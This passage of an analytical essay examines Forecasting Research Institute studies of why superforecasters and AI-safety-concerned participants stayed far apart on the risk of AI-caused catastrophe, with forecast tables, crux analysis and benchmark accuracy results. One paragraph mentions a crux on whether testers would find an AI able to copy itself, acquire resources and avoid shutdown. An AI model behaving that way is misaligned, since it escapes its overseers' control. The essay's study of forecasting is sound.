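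One reader replied that the case for AI extinction is easy to understand. The reader said that it has no long proofs, that a ten-year-old can follow the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and that anyone who missed Bostrom's version has probably seen *The Terminator*. On this view, the participants understood the idea and found it implausible. At least one superforecaster, who had a doctorate in machine learning, fits that description. This participant answered Alexander with specific objections: society adopts technology slowly, power plants need people to maintain them, and several competing AIs are more likely than a single one in charge of everything.

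Alexander and his critics may each be right about different people. People can learn what the worry is in a minute, but they need much longer to learn how its defenders answer a particular objection, as McCluskey found with the forecaster who was stuck on cause and effect.

### Active participants in the XPT

If lack of time had kept the groups apart, the most active participants should have changed their estimates more than the rest. FRI found that few people changed their minds even among the most active, which is some evidence against Alexander's view, but weaker than it seems.

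Counts of comments, forecasts or words written measure activity on a forecasting platform, but not whether a person followed someone else's argument. Participants also chose how active to be, which could bias a comparison of active and quiet participants. Suppose ten more hours on AI would double an undecided superforecaster's estimate but leave a confident one's unchanged, and that the confident ones do most of the posting. The comparison would then show no effect of activity, even though more time would have changed the undecided superforecasters' estimates. It could instead overstate the effect of time if people who enjoy changing their minds post the most. To measure that effect, FRI would have had to pick participants at random and have them spend longer on AI.

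### A second study, on AI alone

FRI ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to test the complaints about engagement. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes Alexander's argument and treats it as the first of four hypotheses. The journal version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

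FRI recruited 22 people. The eleven "sceptics" came from the XPT, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and written good rationales. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

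The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Over the eight weeks each participant worked between 25 and 100 hours, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned. If a typical XPT participant spent about three hours on the core questions about AI extinction and catastrophe, the median sceptic in this project spent more than 25 times as long on AI.

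The forecasts were about "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which is broader than extinction in the XPT. It also includes a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
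| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Little of this change seems to have come from the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Only one cited a better understanding of a point from the debate, about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

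Alexander's explanation implies that the sceptics would raise their forecasts. Five did, but four lowered theirs and one corrected a typo. None finished above 2%, although the AI experts' median in the XPT was 3% for a narrower event. If a quarter of all such sceptics would have reached 3% after a study like this, the chance of finding none among eleven picked at random would be 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. The superforecasters' median in the XPT could have risen to 3% only if at least half of them had finished at 3% or higher.

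The forecaster McCluskey had helped with cause and effect also took part in the second study. He thought its experts were better than the XPT's, and he was still a sceptic afterwards.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

In a closing survey, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group described the sceptics' position recognisably, saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. For the other side, the sceptics listed the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of making AI share human goals, and the commercial pressure to be careless.

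Neither group's summary fully matched the other side's arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival also needs many things to go right, so the burden of proof does not fall only on the people predicting disaster. The omission may mean little, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote just one concerned participant making this argument. The concerned group's summary had no separate entry for the sceptics' view that 2100 is too soon.

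That omission is more interesting because much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction and the loss of half the population.

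Someone who gives a 30% chance to outcomes like these is clearly aware that AI could be dangerous. But the sceptics gave that answer during a project that involved a lot of reading and argument, so we can't infer from it what they believed during the XPT.

### Why Karger rejects poor engagement as the cause

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he thinks "we can reject this hypothesis", but accepted that readers may judge the exchanges differently. He argued that critics who blame engagement should say what the limiting factor is, and he saw no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

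Karger put the time participants spent at 50 to 100 hours, which is too high for most of the concerned group. That error doesn't weaken his argument much, because Alexander's doubts were about people new to the subject, and the concerned participants already worked on it or knew it well. Rosenberg and colleagues are more careful than Karger was in the interview and call the result "moderate evidence" against poor engagement. They allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarise. The Forecasting Research Institute also says it is an open question whether more time, more background research and in-person meetings would work better.

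The study's search for "cruxes" gives another reason to doubt that extra hours would have helped. A crux here is a question that will be answered by 2030 and whose answer would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250, and FRI asked for forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points.

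Part of the reason is arithmetic. If *C* is the event in the crux and *U* is the catastrophe, a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to satisfy

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* given not *C*).

A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% therefore can't expect to become much more worried, because a 10% chance of moving to 1% would already account for the whole 0.1%. According to Karger, the sceptics gave the METR finding a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to about 1%. The concerned group thought the finding was much more likely, and would be reassured if years passed without it.

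The calculation is about future events and doesn't directly measure the effect of further discussion. But the sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while another hundred hours of the same debate would mostly have given them more theory.

### Who was missing from the second study

Alexander was worried about people who hadn't absorbed the case for AI risk, but FRI's selection excluded most of them. More than half of the XPT's superforecasters would have met the numerical condition, since their median estimate was 0.38%. But FRI also required good rationales, which excluded anyone who had entered a low number without arguing for it. The rest had already defended a sceptical view in writing, and people are often slow to abandon a position they have argued for in front of others. An undecided superforecaster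 who had never read about AI risk might have changed their estimate much more in 80 hours.

The study also had no comparison group, and the news about AI changed while it was running. The study could show that well-prepared opponents can argue about AI for two months and still disagree, which makes it hard to blame the crowded schedule alone for the XPT's failure to converge. To answer Alexander's question, FRI would need to recruit people with no firm opinion, give a random half of them the reading, the calls and the 80 hours, and compare the two halves at the end.

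### How the short-run forecasts turned out

In September 2025, FRI compared the XPT's short-run forecasts with what had happened. Of the 38 questions with known answers, four were about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
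|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters predicted that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030.

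Limited time could explain these misses, but several other explanations fit equally well. People who spent a few minutes on an optional question and assumed slow progress would probably make such errors, but experts who had followed AI for years made them too. AI may have progressed faster than the evidence in 2022 gave reason to expect. Participants also didn't underestimate technology in general. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Spending little time on a question could produce errors in either direction, so it doesn't explain why the AI forecasts were too low and the climate forecasts too optimistic.

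Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Neither rule takes much time to apply, so most of these questions evidently did not need long hours of thought.

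FRI also checked whether more accurate forecasters had different views on long-run risk. If ignorance had kept estimates of AI risk low, the more accurate forecasters should have been more worried, but the correlations were all close to zero. This is weak evidence against Alexander, because the accuracy scores mix AI with nuclear weapons, biology and climate, which someone can forecast well without knowing much about AI. Comparing each person's accuracy on the four AI questions with their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would be a better test, though a noisy one.

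Even a superforecaster who had foreseen the benchmark results might have kept the same estimate of extinction. In the 2023 study, progress in many AI capabilities was a poor crux, and the software engineer who became less worried after ChatGPT is an example of why. FRI expects the next batch of XPT answers in 2030. One question in that batch is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

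### The journal article's explanation

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation for the deadlock that doesn't depend on a shortage of time. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who weigh each new piece of evidence methodically and revise their probabilities to match. It would be less puzzling if participants had limited powers of reasoning and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Forecasters who do this when predicting next year's events are soon embarrassed by a miss, but those who made forecasts in 2022 about 2100 won't face that embarrassment.

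The article supports this with two observations. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where events could prove them wrong. They also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk, as people tend to do when they assume others share their views.

If this explanation is right, more time under the same incentives would mostly have given both sides longer to collect supporting evidence. The explanation fits the 2023 study well, but the first observation could hold even if the explanation is wrong, because someone who expects the danger to come from machines far more capable than today's will naturally make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Both observations are also about the people most worried about AI, so they give little reason to think that the superforecasters did the same.

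People can also read the same material, reason carefully and remain far apart for a long time if they start from different places. In the 2023 study, the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several steps.

### Later designs

FRI's follow-up was much narrower than the tournament. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 possible cruxes, at a suggested ten minutes each, and longer ones on four, at about an hour each. That comes to about nine and a half hours, which left the median sceptic about 70 hours for reading and argument. FRI paid by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, so participants could earn more by spending longer on a difficult point.

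Besides the nuclear survey, which drops group discussion, FRI has announced a longitudinal panel of experts on AI progress, which will question the same people over time. Such a panel can track how estimates change as AI does, but long studies lose members even when each round is short. If 5% of the remaining members left each month, 54% would remain after a year, which is about the share of experts who finished the XPT.
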